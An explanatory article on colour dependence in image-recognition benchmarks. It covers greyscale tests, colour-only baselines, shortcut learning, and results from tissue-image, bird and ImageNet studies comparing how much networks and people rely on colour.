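# Colour dependence in vision benchmarks: does standard accuracy overstate generalisation?

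## What does it mean for a benchmark score to depend on colour?

A vision benchmark is a set of images, each with a correct label, and a rule for scoring models that predict those labels. Researchers use benchmarks to compare image-recognition models and to follow progress over the years. A well-known benchmark comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. The 2012 version, from the yearly ImageNet competition, has a thousand classes of objects, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for checking the result (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*).

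In many benchmarks, labels correlate with colours. For example, images labelled "strawberry" are usually red and images labelled "forest" are usually green. A model can then give the right answer from colour without having learned much about the shape of a strawberry or the layout of a forest. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on the colours in the images the model is used on outside the benchmark.

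### Training images, test images and the score

The makers of a benchmark usually split their images at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the model to fit the labels of the training images and does not use the test images. The trained model then labels every test image, and its score is the share it labels correctly. A model that labels 40,000 of 50,000 images correctly scores 80%. Many papers call this top-1 accuracy because only the model's first choice counts. Top-5 accuracy also accepts a correct label among the model's five best guesses. Standard accuracy is the score on test images that come from the same source as the training images, as they do after a random split.

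Splitting the images into training and test sets helps detect memorisation, because a model that has only stored the training images will do badly on new ones. But a model can still score well by relying on a pattern found throughout the collection, since a random split puts that pattern in both sets. If an object is red in 90% of its training images, it will be red in about 90% of its test images too, and a model that has learned to recognise the object by its red colour will do well on both.

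*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and label. It had learned to classify the objects by position rather than appearance. At least three rules would have solved the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more images from the same source cannot distinguish between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large real datasets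 contain such patterns.

Colour can play the same role as position in the toy task. Researchers usually want a model to generalise, meaning to perform well on images outside the training set, including images from other sources and conditions. Standard accuracy measures performance only on new images from the same source as the training set. It does not directly measure performance under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training and test images.

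### How an image stores colour

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. With 8 bits per number, each value ranges from 0 to 255. Black is (0, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255), and pure red is (255, 0, 0). Any pixel with three equal values is a shade of grey.

To turn a colour image grey, a program replaces the three numbers with one weighted sum:

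Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The formula comes from television and appears in the International Telecommunication Union's *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), a standard that dates back to 1982. The same weights appear in *Color conversions*, part of the documentation for the image-processing library OpenCV. The weights are unequal because they estimate how much each channel adds to perceived lightness. Pure green becomes a middling grey of 150 and pure blue becomes a very dark 29. The weights add up to one, so grey pixels do not change. If a model expects three channels, the program copies Y into all of them.

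The conversion keeps luminance, the lightness of a pixel, and discards chroma, which is everything else about its colour. Take a pure red pixel, (255, 0, 0), and a darker green one, (0, 130, 0):

- red: 0.299 × 255 = 76.2
- green: 0.587 × 130 = 76.3

The red and green pixels both round to a grey value of 76. They become the same pixel, (76, 76, 76), so a model cannot recover from the grey image which was red and which was green. The ITU standard stores the missing information in two further signals, R − Y and B − Y, where Y is the grey value. These are about 179 and −76 for the red pixel, and −76 and −76 for the green pixel. The two colours therefore differ only in R − Y, which the grey image does not contain. In general, the formula maps about 16.8 million colours (256 levels in each of three channels) onto 256 greys, or some 65,000 colours to each grey on average.

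Converting an image to greyscale can remove some shape along with the colour. A red berry in front of green leaves would have no visible outline if both colours converted to the same grey. There are also several conversion formulas, and the choice between them matters. Kanan and Cottrell (2012), in *Color-to-Grayscale*, compared thirteen methods on face, object and texture images and found that recognition performance depended on the method. They used older, hand-designed image descriptors, so their figures do not carry over to present networks.

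In the grayscale test, researchers train a model on colour images and then test it on the standard test images converted to grey. They can also keep the colour but make it wrong, by swapping the three channels or inverting every value.

### Three claims about colour

Saying that a benchmark score depends on colour can mean that colour predicts the labels, that a trained model uses colour, or that the model's use of colour fails outside the benchmark. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

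A dataset has a label-colour correlation if colour predicts its labels, regardless of which model is tested. Part of this correlation comes from the world, where some things have a typical colour and others do not. Psychologists call the strength of this link colour diagnosticity, which *Color diagnosticity in object recognition* (Tanaka and Presnell, 1999) defines as the degree to which a colour is associated with, or symptomatic of, a particular object. For example, red is diagnostic of a fire engine but not of a car.

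Tanaka and Presnell measured colour diagnosticity by giving 30 students the names of 48 objects. The students had ten seconds per object to list three perceptual features, and later named each object's typical colour. All of them gave red as the fire engine's typical colour, and 97% had listed it first among the features. They all gave red for the sports car too, but only 23% had listed it first, and Tanaka and Presnell classed the sports car as low in colour diagnosticity. They attribute this to people listing the features that distinguish an object from similar ones, which a typical colour need not do. Keha, Henik and Kalanthroff (2026) surveyed 298 people in the United Kingdom for *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* and again found “fire engine” among the words strongly associated with red.

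How much colour helps to identify an object also depends on the other classes in the benchmark. As Tanaka, Weiskopf and Williams (2001) point out, yellow separates lemons from limes but not from pineapples. Colour can therefore be enough to identify the same images of lemons in one benchmark and hardly help in another. Similarly, colour helps more with some scenes than others, because coasts and deserts have typical colours but cities and bedrooms do not.

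The rest of the correlation comes from how people collect images. If nearly all the cars in a dataset happened to be red, colour would predict the label "car" very well in that dataset, even though it would be no more useful for recognising cars in general.

A model may not use colour even when colour predicts the class. Colour reliance is a property of a trained model, and testing for it requires changing the colours and checking whether the answers change. Alsallakh and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the mid-2010s, and also examined its internal units. In one middle layer, the unit most relevant to the class "strawberry" responded to red objects, while others responded to dots, bumps and roughly triangular natural shapes. Grey strawberries did not activate the red unit, and the network often misclassified them. Performance on lifeboats fell even further,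 by 84%, when the images were turned grey. The lifeboats in the training images had shared a particular colour, and the network relied on it even though lifeboats also have a distinctive shape.

How much a network relies on colour seems to depend more on the dataset than on the network's design. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) compared several networks on a range of datasets. Altering colours reduced accuracy by amounts that differed a good deal between datasets, but different networks showed much the same pattern on a given dataset. This fits the idea that models learn to use colour where it predicts the label, but does not establish it, because the study did not measure how well colour alone predicted the labels in each dataset.

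People use colour to recognise objects, so relying on it is not a fault in itself. *The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found that colour helps people more with colour-diagnostic objects (an effect of 0.43 standard deviations) than with other objects (0.18).

Dependence on colour means that standard accuracy overstates generalisation only if the use of colour fails outside the benchmark. Colour is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the benchmark but not reliably in the conditions of use. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule and call the cue a "shortcut feature". In one of their examples, a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals, but scans from new hospitals exposed a shortcut when the model did surprisingly badly on them. It had learned to recognise the hospital,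 in part from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Strawberries provide a small natural example of colour dependence. Alsallakh and colleagues report that GoogLeNet often misclassified both grey and unripe strawberries. The grey ones exist only in altered photographs, but a model used on a farm would have to handle unripe ones.

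In some tasks, however, colour is part of what the label means. A model that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones should use colour. Alsallakh and colleagues make the same point about "green snakes", a class that is hard to tell from similar snakes without colour. If such a model does badly on grey images, it is probably because the conversion removed information that the label depends on. Researchers should therefore check the labels before treating a large loss in a grayscale test as a defect.

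### An invented example: fire engines and vans

Suppose a test set contains 100 fire engines, 90 of them red, and 100 vans, 10 of them red. One model labels every red vehicle a fire engine and every other vehicle a van. It gets 90 fire engines and 90 vans right, so its standard accuracy is 90%. Another model classifies by shape and gets 85% of each class right. The colour model therefore scores five points higher on standard accuracy.

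Now we test both models in a region where only 30% of fire engines are red and the vans are the same as before. The colour model gets 30 fire engines and 90 vans right, which is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Paint does not change a vehicle's shape, so the shape model still scores 85%. The benchmark therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for this region.

| | Benchmark images | Benchmark images turned grey | New region |
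|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Shape rule | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The middle column shows the results a grayscale test would give, assuming the shapes remain visible. No vehicle looks red in grayscale, so the colour model calls everything a van and gets half the answers right. The fall from 90% to 50% proves that the model relies on colour, but not that it will fail in use. If 90% of the fire engines in the new region were red, the model would still score 90% there, even though its grayscale score would be the same 50%.

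The example also shows why training can favour the colour rule. Suppose that a model can detect both cues and that the cues' errors are independent. When colour and shape disagree on the benchmark images, colour is right about 61% of the time. The model is then most accurate if it follows colour in every disagreement, which means ignoring shape. Real cues are graded and real networks usually combine several of them, so the outcome is seldom this extreme. But Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common training objective for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

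The ranking of the two models depends on how many of the fire engines and vans are red. If a share p of the fire engines and a share q of the vans are red, the colour rule has an accuracy of (p + 1 − q) / 2. With q at 10%, it matches the shape rule's 85% when p is 80%, so the colour model is better in a region where more than 80% of fire engines are red.

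## How much of a label can be predicted from colour alone?

The colour rule in the fire-engine example used only whether a vehicle was red, and it still got 90% of the labels right. Researchers can run a similar check on a real benchmark by training a classifier that receives the colours in each image but not their positions. The accuracy of this colour-only baseline on the test images is a minimum for how well colour predicts the labels, because a finer description of the colours or a better classifier might predict them more accurately.

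### From finding objects to checking benchmarks

Colour-only recognition began as a practical method. Swain and Ballard (1991), in *Color Indexing*, wanted robots to identify known objects in real time. They described each object by its colour histogram, a list of how many pixels fall into each range of colours, and compared it with the histogram of a new image. Their measure, histogram intersection, adds up the overlap in every range. If both histograms list shares of pixels, the formula is

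match = Σ min(Iⱼ, Mⱼ)

where Iⱼ is the share of the image's pixels in colour range j and Mⱼ is the share for the stored object. For example, a mug that is 60% red and 40% white has a match of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with an image that is 50% red, 30% white and 20% brown. Swain and Ballard showed that histograms of multicoloured objects change little when the view changes or something hides part of the object, and that they can distinguish a large number of objects. By the late 1990s, researchers were also training classifiers on colour histograms to sort photographs into categories.

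To check a benchmark this way, researchers first discard the layout of every image. The simplest summary is then the mean colour, which consists of three numbers for the average red, green and blue. A histogram of each channel keeps more colour information, and with 16 ranges per channel it reduces an image of any size to 48 numbers.

Both summaries lose some colour information too. An image that is half pure red, (255, 0, 0), and half pure green, (0, 255, 0), has the same mean as a uniform dark yellow image. Separate histograms for each channel can distinguish these two images, but they cannot distinguish the red and green image from one that is half black and half bright yellow. In both of those images, half the pixels have full red, half have full green and none have any blue. A joint histogram, which counts combinations of the three values, can distinguish them, but with 16 ranges per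 channel it needs 16³ = 4,096 numbers.

Researchers then train a simple classifier on these numbers, often a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. They compare its test accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of a full model, one trained on whole images. Chance is 1/k for k equally common classes. When some classes are much more common than others, a classifier can beat 1/k just by favouring the common ones, so many studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

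If c is chance, a the colour-only accuracy and f the accuracy of the full model, then

(a − c) / (f − c)

is the share of the full model's gain over chance that a classifier can reach from colour alone. It is 0 if colour is useless and 1 if colour does as well as the whole image.

### Identifying a dataset by its colours

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested how well an image's mean colour predicts which of three very large collections (YFCC, CC or DataComp) the image came from. They took a million training images and 10,000 test images from each collection and replaced every image with a plain rectangle of its mean colour. A network trained on these rectangles was right 48.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The same kind of network reached 82.0% on the original images, so mean colour alone gave about 31% of the gain over chance achieved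 with the original images.

Much of this came from YFCC, whose images are darker overall and were easy for the network to identify. The network often confused CC and DataComp, which have similar mean colours. Lightness therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as hue.

Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the pixels within each image. Accuracy was 52.2% when each image was shuffled in a random order and 58.5% when all images were shuffled in the same order. The 52.2% figure is the better measure of colour alone. With a fixed order, each position in the shuffled image always holds a pixel from the same place in the original, so a network can still learn where colours tend to appear, such as which are common near the top of a picture.

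The label in this experiment is the dataset each image came from. The result shows that images from different sources can differ in colour even when the sources are huge and varied, so moving from one source to another can shift the colour distribution. It does not show whether colour predicts object labels such as "dog" or "chair" in any of the three collections.

### Colour in images of stained tissue

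Colour predicts the labels much better in some medical benchmarks. To examine tissue under a microscope, laboratories usually stain thin slices with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. *NCT-CRC-HE* (Ignatov and Malivenko, 2024) examines a popular set of such images from patients with colorectal cancer. The set has nine tissue classes, 100,000 training images and 7,180 test images. The test images come from 50 patients who are not in the training set, so a classifier cannot do well by memorising particular patients' tissue.

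Ignatov and Malivenko trained one random forest on the mean colour and another on a 48-number histogram. They compared both with EfficientNet-B0, a small image-recognition network trained on the full images. The table gives results for six of the classes and for all nine together.

| Tissue class | Mean colour | Colour histogram | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
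| Fat | 75.2% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Lymphocytes (immune cells) | 33.6% | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| Tumour | 48.6% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| Smooth muscle | 33.8% | 55.2% | 99.2% |
| Connective tissue around the tumour | 20.7% | 46.1% | 80.8% |
| All nine classes | 53.8% | 82.2% | 97.7% |

Chance is 11.1%, so the histogram achieved about 82% of the full network's gain over chance and the mean colour about 49%. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between classes. The histogram was nearly as good as the network for fat but far worse for smooth muscle.

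Part of the link between colour and tissue in this dataset comes from image processing. Ignatov and Malivenko found that most background images were corrupted and that almost half of the debris images in the test set had an artificial blue tint. They suspect that a step meant to standardise the stain colours pushed blue values above the maximum of 255, and that the software then capped them at 255.

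Colour still predicts much of the label after better standardisation. In *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) used a sample of 13,500 original, unstandardised images. A simple classifier trained on 40 colour statistics reached 82.3%. After each of six methods for standardising the stain, it still reached between 77.3% and 81.3%.

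Rodrigues and colleagues then turned the images black and white and calculated the same statistics. The classifier still reached 60.4% without chroma or layout, so much of what a "colour-only" baseline measures can be lightness. This matters when comparing the baseline with the grayscale test, which keeps lightness.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Beyond Morphology*, tried colour-only classification on a wider range of cancer images, using four datasets and ten tasks. They described each image in three ways:

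- nine "colour moments", which are the mean, spread and skewness of each channel
- a red-green-blue histogram with the channel means and spreads added, 54 numbers in all
- a histogram of hue, saturation and brightness

They combined each description with four standard classifiers. The table shows the best of the twelve combinations for each task, in balanced accuracy.

| Dataset and task | Chance | Best colour-only result |
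|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (colon), nine tissue types | 11% | 74% |
| PathMNIST, normal or abnormal | 50% | 87% |
| IDC (breast), cancer or normal | 50% | 85% |
| LungHist700 (lung), benign or two cancer types | 33% | 79% |
| BreakHis (breast), benign or malignant, 40× magnification | 50% | 77% |
| BreakHis, benign or malignant, 100× | 50% | 89% |
| BreakHis, benign or malignant, 200× | 50% | 39% |
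| BreakHis, four cancer subtypes, 40× to 200× | 25% | 34–38% |

Colour separated different tissues well but subtypes of one cancer poorly. Kheiri and colleagues explain that the subtypes take up stain similarly and differ mainly in how the cells are arranged.

The highest figure, 89%, needs some caution because it is the best of twelve attempts at the task, and the other eleven scored between 67% and 82%. The results at 200× look wrong. All twelve combinations scored between 30% and 39% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and eleven of the twelve 200× figures for the four subtypes are identical to those at 100×. Kheiri and colleagues describe the 200× results as close to chance and suggest that colour is less useful at high magnification, but an error in the data or the table seems more likely.

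Kheiri and colleagues did not train a full model for comparison, but PathMNIST repackages the colorectal images that Ignatov and Malivenko used. Their network had a balanced accuracy of 96.8% on those classes, and their colour histogram had 76.2%, close to the 74% that Kheiri and colleagues report. Colour alone therefore falls more than 20 points short of a full model on this task.

The two studies draw different conclusions from similar numbers. Kheiri and colleagues propose colour as a cheap first screening for cancer, while Ignatov and Malivenko think their histogram classifier has little practical use because it depends entirely on the colours of one dataset. Whether colour is useful depends on what causes the colour differences. Malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so take up more haematoxylin, which could make cancerous tissue look bluer or darker in any hospital. But laboratories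 also stain and scan differently, as Kheiri and colleagues point out. If most images of one cancer come from one laboratory, a classifier can succeed by recognising the laboratory, much as the pneumonia model recognised hospitals. Both explanations can produce the same colour-only score, so telling them apart requires images from other laboratories.

### Birds and everyday objects

Colour is harder to isolate from other cues in photographs. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that cuts the main object out of its background and makes three new images from it. A depth map keeps the shape, four grey patches keep the texture, and a scrambled image keeps the colour. To make the scrambled image, the system breaks the picture into waves of different widths, shifts them at random and adds them together again, which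 removes the outlines. A separate network processes each image, and a final module combines their outputs into a prediction.

Ge and colleagues then estimated how much each cue contributed to a prediction. For colour, with vᵢ as the outputs of the colour network and p as the probability that the system gives to a class, the contribution is

S = max(0, Σ vᵢ · ∂p/∂vᵢ)

An output adds a lot to this sum if it is large and a small change in it would change p a lot. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, colour contributed most overall. Ge and colleagues consider this reasonable because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers. But colour's share of the total contribution varied widely between species. It was 99% for the Kentucky warbler, 34% for Bewick's wren and 20% for the American pipit. These percentages measure colour's contribution relative to this system's other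 two cues, not accuracy. They may not hold for an ordinary network, which receives all the cues mixed together.

Ge and colleagues report colour-only accuracies for three small sets of ImageNet classes, each chosen by hand so that shape, texture or colour would be the most useful cue. The colour network reached 82% on the 17 "colour" classes, 71% on the 12 "shape" classes and 65% on the 14 "texture" classes, where chance is between 6% and 8%. People who saw the same scrambled images scored 46.5%, 16.8% and 11.1%. A benchmark can therefore contain colour patterns that a network can learn but people hardly notice.

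The 82% probably overstates how well colour alone predicts the label. Scrambling keeps the strength of each wave, which preserves how coarse or fine the pattern was, so some texture may have survived. Ge and colleagues got worse results with histograms of 27 colours, which contain no texture but also lose some colour detail.

Results for a dozen hand-picked classes do not carry over to a whole benchmark with many more classes. No recent study seems to report a colour-only baseline for all of ImageNet or for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and there may be none for Places, a large collection of scenes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that networks trained on ordinary images lose almost all their accuracy on photographs when only colour is left. A classifier trained on colour alone might do better.

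### Why a high score does not prove colour reliance

A high colour-only baseline shows that a model could use colour, but not that it does, because other cues may predict the same labels. Ge and colleagues reached 71% accuracy from colour alone on the 12 "shape" classes. Removing colour from their combined system lowered its accuracy only from 95% to 89%, so shape and texture were enough for most of the images that colour could identify.

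Conversely, a model can depend heavily on colour even when the colour-only baseline is lower. Take four equally common classes: lemons, limes, yellow peppers and green peppers. Suppose shape distinguishes citrus fruits from peppers, but not lemons from limes or yellow peppers from green ones. Colour alone then gives 50% accuracy, and so does shape alone, but together they give 100%. A model that uses both would lose half its accuracy without colour, even though the colour-only baseline is much lower here than on Ge and colleagues' "shape" classes.

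Most of the tissue-image labels could be predicted from colour alone, but a network could learn them almost as well without it. Rodrigues and colleagues trained one EfficientNet-B0 on the coloured images and another on the black-and-white copies. The first reached 91.0% and the second 89.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A high colour-only baseline therefore does not necessarily mean that a full model relies on colour.

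The colour-only baseline is the same for all networks trained on a dataset, but the networks can differ in how much they use colour. When Ignatov and Malivenko shifted the hues of the test images, their EfficientNet-B0, trained with random colour changes, lost about two points at most, while a larger network, DeepCMorph, lost up to six.

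## How much accuracy is lost when test images are turned grey?

The grayscale test turns a trained model's test images grey to measure how much that model depends on colour, which a colour-only baseline does not measure. Networks that recognise objects in photographs have lost between about 1 and 24 percentage points of accuracy. In a few other tasks, networks have lost nearly all their accuracy.

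### Relative accuracy

The simplest measure of the loss is the drop in percentage points, but a 10-point drop is a third of a model's accuracy if it started at 30% and only a ninth if it started at 90%. Many studies therefore report relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. A model that scores 80% in colour and 60% in grey has a relative accuracy of 0.75.

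This simple ratio ignores guessing. The colour rule in the fire-engine example fell from 90% to 50%, which gives a relative accuracy of 0.56. But a coin toss would also get 50% on two equally common classes, so the rule had nothing left. A corrected version subtracts chance from both figures, like the formula for the colour-only baseline:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

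For the colour rule this gives (50 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0. A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing on the altered images, and 1 means it loses no accuracy. A model that does better on the altered images than on the originals scores above 1.

The correction for chance matters most when there are few classes. Suppose two models both fall from 90% to 70% accuracy, giving each an uncorrected relative accuracy of 0.78. If the first model chooses between two classes, its corrected value is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. If the second chooses between ten, its corrected value is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. With a thousand classes, chance is only 0.1%, so the corrected and uncorrected values are almost the same.

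### Two early results that disagree

Two studies from 2017 found very different losses. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) tested VGG-M, a network from 2014, on a subset of ImageNet images. Its top-1 accuracy fell from 72.5% in colour to 48.9% in grey, a relative accuracy of 0.67. Top-5 accuracy fell less, from 89.9% to 73.6%. The researchers call this a preliminary experiment, but they also found units that respond to particular colours at every depth of the network. They concluded that there is no basis for the common belief that colour is dispensable.

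In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) found much smaller losses. They tested three networks and three people on 16 broad categories such as dog, car and bottle. Each person saw 1,280 photographs, half of them in grey, for a fifth of a second each. AlexNet lost 7.7 percentage points in grey, VGG-16 lost 3.8 and GoogLeNet lost 2.9, for a mean loss of 4.81. People lost 1.88 points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

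The human average is only a rough estimate. The three people lost 0.5, 1.3 and 3.9 points, each with a margin of error of more than three points. The largest of these losses was slightly greater than those of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The study therefore gives good evidence that AlexNet relied on colour more than people did, but weaker evidence that the other two networks did.

One reason for the gap between the two studies is that ImageNet's thousand classes are much narrower than the categories in the 16-category test. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network is marked wrong if it mistakes a grey picture of an Irish setter, which has a red coat, for another kind of setter. In the 16-category test, both answers count as "dog". Geirhos and colleagues also ignored any prediction outside the 16 categories, which removed many possible mistakes. The top-5 result for VGG-M fits this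 explanation, since some correct labels were no longer the top guess in grey but stayed among the top five.

The choice of categories probably also matters. The 16 categories are animals, vehicles, furniture and household objects. None is a food, and foods are among the classes that lose the most accuracy when images are turned grey.

The networks differed too. AlexNet lost more than twice as much accuracy as GoogLeNet on the same images. VGG-M, like AlexNet, has five convolutional layers, far fewer than GoogLeNet. Geirhos and colleagues also took their photographs from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the colour versions. This may have made their answers more confident and harder to change.

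*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports greyscale results for ImageNet's validation images across all thousand classes. Its baseline network's accuracy fell from 73.9% in colour to 62.5% in greyscale, a relative accuracy of 0.85. This network was about as accurate in colour as VGG-M had been on its subset, but it lost half as many points. The number of classes therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the two early studies. But 11 points is still more than twice the mean loss on 16 categories, so the number of classes probably explains some of the gap.

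*The Shape of Events* also reports that the same network scored 41.4% when every pixel was turned pure black or pure white, 10.8% on images reduced to thin edges and 3.3% on silhouettes. Most of the information the network used was therefore still present in the shades of grey.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested a much larger group of 88 networks on colour images, grey images and grey images with only 20% of the contrast. They excluded 12 networks, including AlexNet, that classified fewer than half of the low-contrast images correctly, and found very little change in accuracy among the other 76. This removed the networks that performed worst on altered images, so the result does not describe networks in general.

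### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of colour with other cues. They were responding to a well-known 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People tended to identify the object by its shape and networks by its texture, so many researchers concluded that networks are biased towards texture.

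Burgert and colleagues object that such images show which cue wins when two cues conflict. A network may prefer texture in a conflict because it is more noticeable, yet manage well without it on ordinary photographs. The 2019 experiment also left colour out of the comparison. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using four changes in their main comparison:

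- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to grey.

They checked the shape and texture changes on 800 ImageNet images. By their measures, a filter close to the one in the main comparison left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. These measures use grey images, so they cannot be used to check the removal of colour.

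Twenty people then took part in an experiment with 16 categories and 50 photographs per category. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled image from having seen the original. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200 milliseconds to limit further processing. People answered by clicking one of 16 words or "not clear". Burgert and colleagues chose words because the outlines of the icons used in the earlier experiment might have drawn people's attention to shape.

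Twelve networks classified the same images. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above one half. The table shows the accuracy of people and eight of the networks on the original images, and their relative accuracy after each change, not corrected for chance.

| | Original images | Grey | Texture smoothed | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 |
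|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 0.924 | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.276 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.618 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 0.969 | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.647 |
| ViT | 92.9% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.240 |
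| ConvMixer | 87.4% | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.920 | 0.437 |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1% | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.217 |

People lost almost no accuracy when the test images were turned grey. The standard ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2016, lost about 7 percentage points. The newer ConvNeXtV2 lost about 3 points, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, lost 1.5 points. MobileNetV3, which has about a fifth as many parameters as ResNet-50, lost 12 points.

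Turning the images grey reduced accuracy the least of the four changes for people and for eleven of the twelve networks. The exception was ConvMixer, which lost less accuracy with the 3 × 3 shuffle. Every network kept more of its accuracy without colour than with smoothed texture, even though the smoothing filter removes only about half of the texture while greyscale conversion removes all the colour.

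The comparison with shape is less fair, because shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing the ones from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled images. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. Some of the loss in the shuffling tests therefore comes from the added lines, but this network still depends much more on local shape than on colour.

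The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference between 0.924 and 0.948 must come from training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that longer training and more varied changes to the training images encourage a network to use more cues. They also suggest that learning from captions made CLIP more like people, but the amount of data could explain CLIP's result just as well. Four of the twelve networks learned from more images than the usual ImageNet training set contains: EfficientNet, CLIP, ViT and ConvNeXtV2. The first three had the smallest losses in grey, and ConvNeXtV2 tied for fourth. These networks differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that more data reduces reliance on colour.

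The losses in this experiment are probably smaller than they would be on ordinary test images, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, adding some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. When a network gives its answer a probability of 99%, removing colour can lower that probability a lot without changing the answer. A much smaller drop can change the answer for a photograph that the network barely classifies correctly in colour.

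The choice of images may also explain why people lost only 0.1 points here, compared with 1.88 in the 2017 study. However, people can also do well on harder images in grey. In *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision*, Altinordu, Boynton and Fine (2026) asked people whether a named object was present in a real-world scene, shown in colour or grey at nine levels of blur. Blur made the task much harder, but colour made little difference at any level, both for 27 people with unlimited viewing time and for 18 people who saw each scene for 2.5 seconds. Altinordu and colleagues note that colour might still help with other tasks, such as finding berries in a bush.

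### Removing two cues at once

A network may lose little accuracy on grey images because another cue makes up for the missing colour. For example, a network that identifies tigers by both their orange fur and their stripes can still recognise a tiger in a grey image by its stripes. It might lose much more accuracy if the stripes were removed too.

Burgert and colleagues removed cues in pairs to test whether texture was hiding a strong reliance on colour. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on smaller collections of photographs. The network did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture and worst with only colour. This order matches the results for single cues, which makes a strong hidden reliance on colour less likely. But the possibility remains, because the filter meant to remove texture leaves much of it in place.

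Learning from ImageNet first also helped in Burgert and colleagues' single-cue tests, which used four smaller collections of flowers, pets and various objects. Networks that had learned from ImageNet lost only a little accuracy in grey, while those trained on the small collections alone lost more when either colour or texture was missing. The networks without ImageNet training were also much less accurate in colour, reaching 52% on the flowers compared with 92% for the others. With few training images, a network may rely on simple cues such as petal colour because it has not learned finer differences in shape.

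### Medical and aerial images

Colour matters more in some kinds of image than in everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five medical and five aerial datasets, and reported relative accuracy corrected for chance. The medical images showed colon tissue, blood cells, skin, retinas and chest X-rays. Accuracy fell substantially on most of these datasets when the test images were turned grey, but not on the X-rays, because they are already grey.

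The aerial networks depended most on texture, but they also lost notable accuracy on grey images. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this is because colour is closely linked to land type. For example, farmland and beaches can both be large areas without a distinctive outline, so a network has to tell them apart by colour and fine pattern.

Some of the difference from photographs comes from the training. The aerial networks lost up to 20% less without colour or texture when Burgert and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet. But the overall pattern stayed much the same, so the images themselves seem to account for a good part of the difference.

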